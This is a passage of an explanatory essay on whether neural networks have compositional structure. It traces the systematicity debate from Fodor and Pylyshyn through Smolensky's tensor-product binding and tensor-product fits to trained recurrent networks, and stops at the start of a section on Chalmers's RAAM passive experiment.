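# When a neural network can be said to have compositional structure

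## The systematicity argument and what it demands of a network

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how those parts are combined. A reader who knows English word order and the words "plumber", "bishop" and "thanked" can understand "the plumber thanked the bishop" without having seen it before. Linguists apply the principle to languages. Many philosophers and psychologists also apply it to thought, holding that a thought has parts much as a sentence does. Since the 1980s they have argued over whether the internal states of a neural network could have parts in that sense.

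A neural network is a computational system that turns one list of numbers into another. In the standard description, given by Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. No programmer writes in the rules. For any given input, a layer with a thousand units produces a list of a thousand numbers, called its activation vector. If the input is "John loves Mary", this list contains whatever the layer passes on about John, Mary and love, but it is far from obvious that anything in it should be called a part.

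### The argument of 1988

The classic case against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a neural network, is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They note that connectionists and classical theorists agree that the mind has states that represent things, but disagree about how those states relate to one another. Connectionists hold that one state can only excite or inhibit another, while classical theorists hold that one state can also be part of another.

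They illustrate this with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A", so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. The classical machine has a tape, and it writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there. The expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains an "A". The network's "A&B" node has no meaningful parts. Only its label contains an "A", and the machine would run exactly as before if someone swapped all the labels around. Spreading the node over many units doesn't help, because it gives the node physical parts that don't represent anything.

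Two commitments define a classical architecture. First, complex representations have constituents that are physically present whenever the whole is, and these constituents and their arrangement determine the content of the whole. Second, operations are sensitive to structure, so a rule that takes P&Q to P applies to any expression of that form, however long P and Q are. Fodor and Pylyshyn also require that the physical counterparts of the symbols cause the system's behaviour, which rules out a machine that holds structured expressions but ignores their structure.

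The argument then runs as follows.

1. The capacity to think one thought comes with the capacity to think its rearrangements. Nobody can think that John loves the girl and yet be unable to think that the girl loves John. This is systematicity.
2. Inferences cluster in the same way. Whoever can infer P from P&Q&R can also infer it from P&Q. This is inferential coherence.
3. The clustering is pervasive, so it needs an explanation.
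4. Shared constituents explain it, provided that mental operations respond to them.
5. A network of nodes without constituents could have the clusters or lack them, so its architecture explains neither outcome.
6. Therefore the mind, at the level of its thoughts, is not such a network.

An older argument starts from productivity, the capacity to form and understand unboundedly many sentences from finite means. Fodor and Pylyshyn think the argument is sound, but it idealises people's capacity as unbounded, and their opponents rejected that idealisation. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the connectionist movement, pointed out that people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The reply is that people easily understand the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also has many clauses but adds each new one at the end. The systematicity argument is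 meant to reach the same conclusion without appealing to infinity.

The evidence for systematicity is mostly everyday observation. A tourist can memorise one page of a phrase book and not know the next, but native speakers don't know their language in this piecemeal way. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals without language, saying it would be odd to find a creature that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. They report no experiment on this. They are honest that they are only "prepared to bet" on it, but a premise about all minds seems to need more support.

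Step 4 also requires a constituent to make the same contribution wherever it occurs. The idiom "kicked the bucket" fails this requirement, because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean elsewhere doesn't help someone understand it. Inference also depends on words keeping the same meaning. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

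For step 5, suppose that a network represents John's loving the girl by switching on three features: John-as-agent, loves, and girl-as-patient. If each feature is atomic, John-as-agent is no more related to John-as-patient than to has-a-handle, despite their similar names, and a network could easily have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that such a theory treats a mind's possible thoughts as a list, which could contain any collection of items. A connectionist could decide to build only networks that have a node for bRa whenever they have one for aRb. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this stipulates the pattern without providing a mechanism to enforce it.

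### Fail or merely implement

None of this shows that networks cannot behave systematically. Everyone in the debate agreed that a network can be wired to run a classical symbolic program. The 1988 paper is best known for the dilemma that follows. If a network lacks constituents, it fails to explain systematicity, and if it has constituents and operations that respond to them, it merely implements a classical architecture. Such an implementation describes how the mind's program runs on its hardware but leaves the psychology unchanged. The paper compares this to modeling molecules, which people do without claiming to have a new theory of geology.

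*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts an objection that the philosopher David Chalmers raised in 1993. The argument that networks lack systematicity relies on basic features of all networks, namely units, weights and spreading activation. Networks that implement classical programs have those features too, so if the argument worked, it would prove that they also lack systematicity, which is absurd. A defender can answer that the argument targeted only networks described as labelled nodes with causal links, and that in an implementation the content belongs to larger structures. That seems right as a reading of the text, but it narrows the conclusion considerably. The argument then counts against a style of theory, but shows nothing about a trained network whose internal organisation nobody designed or has yet described. Paul Smolensky, the most persistent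 of the connectionist respondents, conceded that systematicity needed explaining and proposed vectors that combine roles with fillers.

The objection that a network merely implements a classical architecture also loses its force when the question is how a particular trained network works. It was embarrassing in 1988 because connectionists wanted a rival theory of the mind. For someone studying a trained network, it would be a substantial finding that training had produced constituents and structure-sensitive operations.

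### Four sentences on a list

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a small example to show why complete behaviour is not enough. They describe a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If R is "sees", and a and b are Ann and Bill, these say that Ann sees herself, Ann sees Bill, Bill sees Ann, and Bill sees himself. The simplest way to store this language is a table with four entries, each an unanalysed whole. A mind with this table passes every possible test in the language.

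Each of the four entries can be present or absent, so there are sixteen possible tables, and nothing about the table format makes any of them more likely than the others. If every mind in the population has the full table, then on the theory that minds store lists, this is a coincidence. If each mind instead has the names a and b, the relation R, and a rule that allows any name on either side of R, it can form all four sentences, and a mind that had only three would be surprising. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that a list may be the most efficient way to implement so small a language, but they object that it doesn't explain why all four entries are present.

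The puzzle in the example, however, is a pattern across many minds. A single network trained on all four sentences poses no such puzzle, because the training data explain why it has mastered all four. There is something to explain only when the network masters a sentence it was not trained on.

The philosopher Gareth Evans used a larger toy language to turn this into a test, which Russin and colleagues describe. Ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might know a separate fact for each sentence. Both would perform identically on these sentences, so the test is to teach them a new name, z, in a single sentence, Fz, and see whether they understand Gz and Hz. The speaker who knows the rule should, but the other has no basis for doing so. Evans also allowed for examining the speaker's internal states,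 which is more direct.

### Objections and repairs

Kenneth Aizawa accepted much of the case against networks but argued that it also applies to classical systems. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his counterexample to the claim that compositionality entails systematicity. The counterexample is a symbol-manipulating machine with the words John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but blocks the three reversals. The machine is compositional because every sentence it writes has proper constituents with constant meanings, but it is not systematic because it cannot write the reversals.

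A classicist can add the assumption that the program has no such blocks, but Aizawa compares this to a move in Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy's system could accommodate this only with a special hypothesis tying their circles to the Sun's, whereas in the Copernican system it follows from both planets orbiting closer to the Sun than the Earth does. Adding recursion does not solve the classicist's problem either, because a recursive grammar guarantees that a system with the sentence S also has not-S and not-not-S, but not that a system with "John loves Mary" also has "Mary loves John".

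The best reply appeals to defaults. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that to block the reversals, one has to split the names into those that may come first and those that may not, and a grammar with this split is strictly more complex than one without it. A list can drop an entry without becoming more complex. The reply has force, but it relies on some pressure towards simple grammars, because constituents alone do not guarantee systematicity. A connectionist may then say that training exerts a similar pressure on networks, and whether it does is a matter for experiment. Russin and colleagues report that Robert Hadley similarly argued in the 1990s that it is too strong to demand that systematicity follow of necessity from the architecture, since classical architectures do not meet that demand.

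According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Steven Phillips and William Wilson used category theory, a branch of mathematics that characterises structures by the maps between them, to identify which symbolic theories must be systematic, rather than systematic only by default. A standard construction from that field, the product, shows how such a requirement can arise. The product of a set of names with itself comes with two maps, one returning the first name in a pair and the other returning the second. For any choice of a first and a second name, exactly one element of the product must yield both. If the set contains John and Mary, the four ordered pairs meet this condition. Without the pair (Mary, John), no element matches the choice of Mary first and John second, so the remaining three pairs are not a product. A theory on which minds represent relations by products therefore excludes Aizawa's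 machine. The mathematics alone does not explain why minds should use products rather than a collection with some pairs missing.

Other critics doubt the premise. Robert Cummins supplied one of the few explicit definitions: a system is systematic if, whenever it can process a sentence, it can also process the variants produced by permuting its constituents or, more strongly, by substituting others of the same grammatical category. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, adopts a version of this definition and shows that English violates it in many places. "John put his gear down" and "John stowed his gear" are grammatical, but "John put his gear" and "John stowed his gear down" are not. Similarly, "Alice showed Martha the book" is grammatical but "Alice described Martha the book" is not, and the reason apparently involves which syllable of the verb is stressed.

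One could defend systematicity by placing "put" and "stow" in different, finer categories, but those categories would have to be justified on other grounds. Johnson objects to this defence with three verbs. "Mary boiled the meat" has the short form "the meat boiled", "Mary ate the meat" has "Mary ate", and "cook" allows both. The defence needs three separate categories here, whereas linguists use two overlapping ones, and so can explain why "cook" resembles both "boil" and "eat". More seriously, the claim of systematicity becomes empty if one may refine categories at will, because any set of judgements about sentences counts as systematic under some sorting of the words. A network that accepted "John loves Sue" and rejected "Sue loves John" would then have learned a perfectly systematic language with peculiar word classes.

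Systematicity is even harder to establish for thought, because nobody can inspect a thought's parts. Cummins suspected that our confidence about John and Mary comes from the sentences, since one is visibly a permutation of the other. He suggested that perception might be systematic in its own right, since anyone who can see two objects in a scene can also see them with their places exchanged. Johnson doubts even this, because one can see a small black box inside a large glass sphere but not the sphere inside the box.

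Johnson's objection undermines the idea that systematicity is a plain datum that any theory either captures or misses. Fodor and Pylyshyn had hedged, writing that words make a roughly constant contribution "insofar as a language is systematic". Johnson also credits whatever regularity language has to a recursive syntax operating over constituents, which is most of what they wanted. The objection therefore doesn't rule out constituents, but the case for them has to rest on something other than intuition about what minds can think.

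### Behaviour and representation

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties that often share a name. Behavioural systematicity means handling new combinations correctly, judged from outputs alone. Representational systematicity means having internal states with reusable constituents that the system's operations use. The 1988 argument concerned representational systematicity, but much later work on networks, including most benchmarks, tests behaviour. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, for instance, base their claim to have met the 1988 challenge on behaviour.

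Compositional structure relates to systematic behaviour as competence relates to performance, and either can occur without the other. Vegner and colleagues take an example from animal psychology, in which an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose, from two further pairs, the one whose members are also identical. Experiments by Michael Young and colleagues showed that some animals solve this task without reasoning about the relation "same", by responding to how much variety a set of items contains. Conversely, a child may fail a test out of boredom despite having the ability it measures. A network may likewise have well-structured representations in one component and fail because a later component processes them badly.

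Success on a task is therefore evidence of constituents only if no shortcut would solve it. When a network succeeds at such a task, the classical theorist expects to find constituents inside. Vegner and colleagues observe that examining the network and finding none would overcome the challenge of 1988. This makes the argument testable in a way that it hardly was at the time.

### What "approximates" can mean

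A cautious description of a successful network is that it approximates a compositional system. This description covers at least three situations. Suppose a language has ten names and one verb, which gives a hundred sentences of the form "John loves Mary", and three networks each have to report who loves whom. Each network gets ninety sentences right.

The list network has stored ninety sentences with their answers. It resembles a compositional system only in that it gives the same answers on the tested inputs.

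The noisy network represents the lover in one part of its activation vector and the beloved in another, and applies a single rule to whatever the two parts contain. It garbles about one sentence in ten, but these errors do not count against structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves point out that exact rules can produce inexact behaviour when they are implemented in a medium with continuous values or when the inputs are noisy.

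The patchwork network has ten local rules, one for each name in first position. Its rule for John makes John the lover in any sentence that starts with "John" and makes whoever is named last the beloved. Nine of these rules work, and the one for Mary is broken.

All three networks score 90 percent, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The pattern of errors hints at a difference, because the patchwork network's ten failures all begin with "Mary", but new inputs separate the networks properly. If each network is taught one sentence with a new name, "Zoe loves John", and learns whatever its design allows, twenty further sentences about Zoe are possible. The list network gets none of them right, the noisy network gets about eighteen, and the patchwork network gets nine. Those nine are the sentences in which Zoe comes last, after a name whose rule works. The patchwork network fails every new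 sentence in which Zoe comes first.

This was easy to predict because the example specified the network's mechanism. With a real network, the tester has to guess which new inputs would expose a patchwork, and if there are many local rules, each covering a narrow range of inputs, even a long series of tests may fail to reveal it. Language models are harder to test because the training text is so large that, as Millière and Buckner note, it is hard to tell whether a model has generalised or has met similar constructions before. Knowing the mechanism supports predictions that the test score alone does not. If the noisy network can apply its rule again to clauses inside clauses, and its errors are independent, it should handle about 73 percent of sentences with three clauses, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.729. The patchwork network has no rules for embedded clauses, so it should handle none of these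 sentences.

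## Roles and fillers combined in one vector: Smolensky's tensor products

In the noisy network from the last example, the lover occupies one part of the activation vector and the beloved another. Many connectionist models of the 1980s represented structure this way. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time and had a separate pool of units for each position. Each pool works like a computer register, which holds one value at a time. The method is simple, but every new position needs its own units.

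Smolensky proposed a more general scheme in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He began it as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A role is a position in a structure, such as agent (the one who loves) or patient (the one who is loved), and a filler is the item that occupies it. In this scheme, both are patterns over many units, and every unit can help represent every constituent.

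### Multiplying and adding

Suppose a network represents John by the vector (3, 1) and Mary by (1, 2). Adding the two gives (4, 3) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". To distinguish the sentences, we also need vectors for the roles. Let agent be (1, 0) and patient be (0.6, 0.8).

To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and keeps all the results. This operation is the outer product, or tensor product, with the symbol ⊗. For "John loves Mary" it gives:

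- John as agent: (3, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) = (3, 0, 1, 0)
- Mary as patient: (1, 2) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)
- the sentence, which is their sum: (3.6, 0.8, 2.2, 1.6)

The same steps turn "Mary loves John" into (2.8, 2.4, 2.6, 0.8), so the two sentences now have different vectors. In general, a structure with fillers f₁, f₂, … in roles r₁, r₂, … has the vector f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …. The example omits the verb because a third role would need a third dimension.

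### Getting John back

To find the agent, the network splits the sentence vector into two pairs, (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6). It multiplies each pair, number by number, by a two-number readout vector and adds the products. Each sum is one number of the answer.

Reading out the agent with the agent vector itself, (1, 0), gives (3.6, 2.2), which is John's vector, (3, 1), plus 0.6 times Mary's. Reading with the patient vector gives (2.8, 2.6), which is Mary's vector plus 0.6 times John's. The 0.6 is the overlap between the two role vectors, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8. If the role vectors were at right angles, the overlap would be zero, and each readout would give only the filler of its own role.

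Reading with a different set of vectors, one for each role, solves this problem. These are called dual vectors. The agent's dual vector is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with the agent vector is 1, and its dot product with the patient vector is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the patient doesn't affect the result. Applying it to the sentence gives (3.6 − 0.6, 2.2 − 1.2) = (3, 1), which is exactly John. The patient's dual vector is (0, 1.25), and applying it to the sentence gives (0.8 × 1.25, 1.6 × 1.25) = (1, 2), which is exactly Mary.

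Smolensky proved that this always works if each role has at most one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the verb had the role vector (0, 1). The patient vector would then equal 0.6 times the agent vector plus 0.8 times the verb vector, so any readout vector that had a zero dot product with the agent and verb vectors would also have a zero dot product with the patient vector. A two-dimensional space has room for only two independent role vectors, and n roles need at least n dimensions.

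With more roles than dimensions, the scheme degrades gradually instead of failing at a fixed limit. Smolensky showed that if the role vectors point in random directions, the expected interference between two roles shrinks as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. By his formula, a network with 100 dimensions for roles can hold about thirteen bindings before the expected interference is as large as the filler being read. He considers this estimate very conservative because errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

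Nesting requires larger vectors. In "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", the filler of one role is itself a sentence, so its whole vector must go through another outer product. If word vectors have 100 numbers and role vectors have ten, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, a sentence inside a sentence 10,000, and a third level 100,000. Smolensky also describes a version with one role for each position in a branching tree, but keeping these roles independent requires twice as many dimensions with every level. He acknowledges the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units and leaves the problem open. Any finite network can therefore recover fillers exactly only up to some depth of nesting. This limits the method as an explanation of productivity, though people have trouble with deep nesting too.

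### Fodor and McLaughlin's objections

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) denied that any of this answers the 1988 argument. They held Smolensky to the classical requirement that whenever the whole is tokened, that is, physically present, its constituents are too. But the vector (3.6, 0.8, 2.2, 1.6) does not contain John's numbers, 3 and 1, and the network may never have had a separate state for John at all. They argued that John's vector, being absent, cannot cause anything and so cannot explain why the network goes on to treat John as the lover. In their view, only the four activities that the units actually have can explain that.

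Fodor and McLaughlin also object that a tensor product network can be systematic, but nothing in the architecture requires it to be. Someone could build one that forms the vector for "John loves Mary" and never the vector for "Mary loves John". They wanted an explanation of why systematicity holds as a matter of law, and an architecture that merely permits it doesn't provide one.

The sentence vector alone does not determine its parts, which strengthens the first objection. If the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four numbers would represent an agent (3.6, 2.2) and a patient (0.8, 1.6), and neither is the vector for John or Mary. Splitting the sum into John and Mary therefore depends on a choice of roles, and it is fair to ask what in the network determines that choice.

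The natural answer is the rest of the network. Suppose that later layers read the agent with (1, −0.75), and that Bill has the vector (0, 2). If we subtract John-as-agent from the sentence vector and add Bill-as-agent, the result is (0.6, 0.8, 3.2, 1.6). The later layers now recover Bill's vector for the agent role and still recover Mary's for the patient role. John's contribution therefore makes a specific difference to what the network does, even though no unit holds it. Even if the unit activities cause everything the network does, John's contribution can still count as a cause, just as the symbols in an ordinary computer do although they consist of voltages.

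The later layers can also respond to structure without reading out any names. For example, a layer can replace each pair (x, y) in the sentence vector with (0.6x + 0.8y, 0.8x − 0.6y). This turns the vector for "John loves Mary" into (2.8, 2.4, 2.6, 0.8), the vector for "Mary loves John", and it swaps agent and patient in the same way whatever names fill those roles. It is the kind of rule Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for, one that applies to an expression because of its form. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the term "functional compositionality" for this kind of structure, whose parts a system can recover and use even though they are not physically present in the whole.

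Changing only the role vectors raises a further difficulty for the tokening requirement. With agent as (1, 0) and patient as (0, 1), "John loves Mary" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). John's numbers now sit in the first and third units and Mary's in the second and fourth, so both constituents are physically present. Smolensky points out that, when every unit simply takes a weighted sum of its inputs, networks with registers and networks with spread-out roles behave in exactly matching ways, except in how they learn and how damage to single units affects them. It would be strange if one of them explained systematicity and the other didn't. But Smolensky acknowledges that the match fails once units apply a nonlinear function, as they do in nearly all networks that people train.

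Classical architectures don't make systematicity necessary either, since they permit unsystematic minds, as Aizawa's machine has already shown. A connectionist can borrow the classicist's reply that systematicity is the default, because if each name and each role has a single vector, leaving out "Mary loves John" takes an extra restriction. But this reply depends on the single vectors, and a network could just as well learn one pattern for John-as-agent and an unrelated one for John-as-patient. Goodale and Mascarenhas observe that connectionist explanations of systematicity have needed considerable mathematical ingenuity, always in the form of strong constraints on the architecture. If someone must impose the scheme by hand, the 1988 charge of stipulation applies again.

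### Symbolic rules as approximations

Smolensky did not think he was describing an implementation of a classical system. In *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he had argued that symbolic rules describe a network only approximately, as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. The exact laws concern the units and their connections, and single units usually don't stand for anything as meaningful as John. In his 1990 paper, he added that a network built merely to run symbolic rules would be faster and more fault-tolerant, but as brittle as any other symbolic system. In a 1995 passage quoted in Millière's *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (2022), he denied that anyone could give a complete and precise account of mental processes purely in terms of constituents with context-independent meanings.

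Smolensky used tensor products to escape the dilemma that a network either fails to explain systematicity or merely implements a classical architecture. The vectors have constituents, which explain why behaviour is largely systematic. But the processing follows numerical laws that symbolic rules don't fully capture, so the network is more than an implementation. Guarini defends a version of this view in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, arguing that tensor products can account for representational systematicity without implementing a classical architecture.

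In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) read Smolensky as claiming that the vectors encode classical trees and that the structure of those trees explains compositionality "acausally". He objected that this takes the explanatory benefits of classical trees without giving the trees a causal role. He has a point, because an encoding explains behaviour only if the network's processes use it, as the readout and reversal operations above do. Gödel, for example, showed how to code any logical formula as a whole number from which the formula can be recovered, but a calculator that adds such numbers isn't reasoning about formulas.

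Smolensky's claim that the symbolic description is approximately correct can be tested only if he also specifies where it goes wrong. If a network reads the agent with the role vector (1, 0), it gets John plus 0.6 times Mary instead of John alone. The theory predicts the direction and size of this error, and it predicts that roles with similar vectors will be confused more than roles with dissimilar ones. A classical theorist can attribute errors to noise but would need a further assumption to explain this pattern.

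If the network reads with (1, −0.75) instead, there is no error to explain. The symbolic description is then exact, at least for this operation, and it is hard to deny that the network implements a small classical system in an unusual format. So the tensor product alone does not settle the dispute between Smolensky and his critics. Much depends on how a given network reads and transforms its vectors, which philosophers cannot work out from the definition of the tensor product.

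### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen, Smolensky and colleagues tested whether training produces this scheme without anyone imposing it by hand. They used recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and update a single activation vector at each step. One network, the encoder, turned a string of one to six digits into a vector of 60 numbers. Another, the decoder, had to reproduce the string from that vector alone. Neither network's design specified roles or fillers. After training on 40,000 strings, the standard version reproduced 99.9 percent of strings correctly.

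The researchers then trained a separate network to imitate the encoder. This imitator could only learn a vector for each digit and each role, add up the outer products, and pass the sum through one fixed linear map. The researchers chose the roles in advance. In one scheme a digit's role was its position from the left, in another its position from the right, and in a third both. A fourth scheme gave every digit the same role, which keeps track of the digits but not their order. Other schemes based the role on a digit's neighbours or on its place in a tree.

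To judge the imitation, they replaced the original encoder with the imitator and fed its vectors to the original decoder without retraining. The substitution accuracy is the share of strings that the decoder still got right. They repeated this for networks trained to reverse a string, to sort it, or to output its digits alternately from the left and right ends. The results for four of the role schemes were as follows.

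| Task of the network | From the left | From the right | From both ends | No position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the string | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Interleave it | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The low scores show that the method cannot make just any network look compositional. Which roles fit depends on the task and the architecture. For sorting, where the original order is irrelevant, ignoring order barely lowers the score. Networks that build and unpack their vectors along a tree reached 0.96 with tree roles and less than 0.10 with every other scheme. Networks that process the string in both directions at once fitted no scheme well, with a best score of 0.18, though they were also worse at the task itself. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether these networks used an untested role scheme,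 some other kind of structure or no robust structure at all.

Smolensky's original proposal did not include the linear map at the end of the imitator, but the map turns out to be essential. Without it, substitution accuracy on the reversal network never exceeded 0.001. The map also limits what a good fit can show. Ten digits in six positions make sixty possible bindings. The imitators had 20 dimensions for fillers and 20 for roles, enough for all sixty bindings to be linearly independent. If they are, the map can send each one to any vector. A perfect fit would then show that the encoding is a sum of separate contributions, one for each digit in its position. It would not show that the digits are reusable, as constituents are supposed to be, because the contribution of a 7 in first place might have nothing in common with that of a 7 in third place.

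Better evidence for reuse comes from a side experiment on the reversal network, in which the imitator was given smaller digit vectors. Its accuracy was 0.82 with three numbers per digit and 0.92 with six. Every position had to use those same few numbers, which would be hard if the network had an unrelated code for each digit in each position. As Smolensky's theorem suggests, accuracy rose with the size of the role vectors until they had six dimensions, one for each position, and then levelled off. There is less support for the outer product itself, because an imitator that multiplied only the corresponding numbers in the two vectors, instead of every pair, did equally well once its vectors had 60 dimensions.

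The results were much weaker on ordinary English. McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to four sentence encoders that other groups had trained on tasks such as predicting neighbouring sentences, rating film reviews or judging whether one sentence follows from another. For most of them, a scheme that ignored word order did nearly as well as schemes with positions or trees. Analogy tests found some sensitivity to structure. If words have roles counted from the left, for instance, the encoding of "I see now" minus that of "I see" should equal the encoding of "you know now" minus that of "you know". The researchers suspect that the training tasks explain the weak results, because a system can do well on them while largely ignoring word order, as the sorting network ignored the order of its digits.

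### Roles that the analyst did not choose

An analyst who picks the roles in advance can miss structure they didn't anticipate. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, therefore let the imitator learn its own roles. They tested this approach on SCAN, an artificial language in which commands such as "jump opposite left" translate into sequences of actions, here two left turns and a jump. The recurrent network they analysed translated 98.47 percent of the test commands correctly. The best handwritten role scheme, based on neighbouring words, reached a substitution accuracy of only 44 percent, while the learned roles reached 94.83 percent.

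That figure comes from an imitator that could blend several roles for one word, which is hardly what a classical theorist means by a role. Accuracy fell to 81.71 percent when the researchers limited each word to its single most likely role, but recovered to 92.44 percent after they retrained the imitator on those single roles. The imitator therefore keeps most of its accuracy when each word has only one role.

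The imitator had fifty roles available and used sixteen. Soulos and colleagues worked out by hand when it assigned each one, and their list of 47 conditions predicts all the roles correctly in 98.7 percent of commands, including commands outside the training set. In "jump around left after walk thrice", for example, "left" gets role 8 because it is the last word before "after", and "thrice" gets role 46 because it is the last word of the command. The list is odd, because role 46 also goes to the action word in some simple commands, and several conditions depend on words elsewhere in the command. A role that can depend on everything around a word could turn any encoding into roles and fillers. The researchers respond that the commands contain 151,688 words in all, and a scheme that treated every occurrence as a special case could need that many conditions. Forty-seven is far fewer, though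 still far more than one would write down for a language this simple.

They then replaced single words in the encoder's vectors. From the vector for "jump opposite left" they subtracted the fitted contribution of "opposite" and added that of "around", adjusting other words' roles where the 47 conditions required it. The decoder should then produce alternating turns and jumps, the translation of "jump around left". It did so with high accuracy, even after several successive replacements. This is the John-for-Bill replacement carried out in a trained network, and it is evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that such constituents cannot make a causal difference.

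The swap test does not settle how the decoder works. If the encoding is close to a sum of contributions, swapping one of them yields roughly the vector that the encoder would have produced for the new command. A decoder that had learned a separate response to each region of the vector space would then pass as easily as one that reads roles and applies rules to them. The high score on unseen commands rules out a memorised list, but not separate rules for different regions. Soulos and colleagues note that recurrent networks trained on SCAN fail badly on some kinds of new combination, and they suggest that such a convoluted role scheme may be part of the reason. If so, a network can have constituents and still fall well short of behavioural systematicity.

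Soulos and colleagues also tried learned roles on the four English sentence encoders. These roles fitted three of the four better than any handwritten scheme did, but the researchers still found little evidence of compositional structure.

### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for every word instead of compressing a sentence into one. Soulos and colleagues left transformers out because their method needs a single vector. They describe how Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues got around this by fitting the older kind of imitator to the vector that BERT, an early transformer, computes for a special marker at the start of the text. Roles based on a word's place in the sentence's grammatical tree fitted better than roles counted from the left or the right. This suggests that BERT uses the tree structure, but one scheme can fit better than its rivals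 even if the model doesn't use the structure the scheme describes.

In a June 2025 talk, McCoy (2025) still presented it as a hypothesis that neural networks implicitly structure their representations as tensor products, and cited the recurrent-network study and a 2022 dissertation as tests of it. The question looks unsettled for transformers. The substitution and replacement results above come from small recurrent networks that were trained on artificial strings and had to encode a whole sequence in one vector. Transformers don't have this constraint. Millière suggests that they approximate variable binding by routing information between subspaces that act as memory, in which case a fit to any single vector could miss much of the structure. Studies of how language models keep track of which property belongs to which person have mostly looked at the vectors of individual words.

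## Operating on a sentence without taking it apart: Chalmers's passive network

The operation that turned the vector for "John loves Mary" into the vector for "Mary loves John" did not extract either name, but someone had to choose the role vectors and the weights by hand. Around 1990, several researchers tried to get networks to learn both the code for a sentence and an operation on that code. They built on the computer scientist Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM).

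### Compressing a tree into thirteen numbers

An auto-associative network must reproduce its input. This is hard only because the middle layer has fewer units than the input, so the network must find a shorter code from which it can rebuild the input. Pollack, in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, calls the half that shortens the input the compressor and the half that rebuilds it the reconstructor. He made the code the same length as each input item, so the code for a phrase can go back into the compressor as one item of a larger phrase. By repeating this, the network can encode a whole tree.

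In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), Chalmers describes a RAAM he built in 1990 for short English sentences. It takes three items at a time, each a list of 13 numbers. Every word has its own fixed list, and so does "nil", which fills empty places. To encode "Michael is loved by John", the network starts with the smallest phrases.

1. The compressor takes "is", "loved" and nil, which make 39 numbers, and returns 13 numbers. These are the code for "is loved".
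2. It takes "by", "John" and nil, and returns the code for "by John".
3. It takes "Michael" and the two phrase codes, and returns 13 numbers for the whole sentence.

To decode a sentence, the reconstructor turns its code into three lists of 13 numbers. The first should be close to the list for "Michael". The other two are phrase codes, which the reconstructor has to expand again to reach the words. A RAAM therefore also needs a way to tell words from codes that need more expanding, which Brandeis University's *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding* calls a terminal test.

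The network is trained on each of these steps separately. It takes three items as input and outputs a reconstruction of them, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. In step 3, two of the items are codes that the network itself has produced, so they change whenever the weights do. Pollack's method recomputes these codes during training so that the codes and the weights stabilize together. Training does not check the decoding of a deep tree from top to bottom. The tree is recovered intact only if each recovered code is close enough to the original for the next expansion to work.

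With tensor products, every level of nesting multiplies the length of the vector. A RAAM code stays the same length however deep the tree is, but it can hold only limited detail. One of Pollack's networks, with ten numbers per code, could represent only 32 trees outside its training set. Researchers at Brandeis University blame problems in the original design for RAAMs' failure to scale up to large applications.

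Pollack also trained a small network to turn the code for a sentence like "John loved Mary" directly into the code for "Mary loved John". His four nouns make 16 sentences of this form. The network learned 12 of them and got the other four right, although it had no explicit mechanism for finding the two names and exchanging them.

### The experiment with passives

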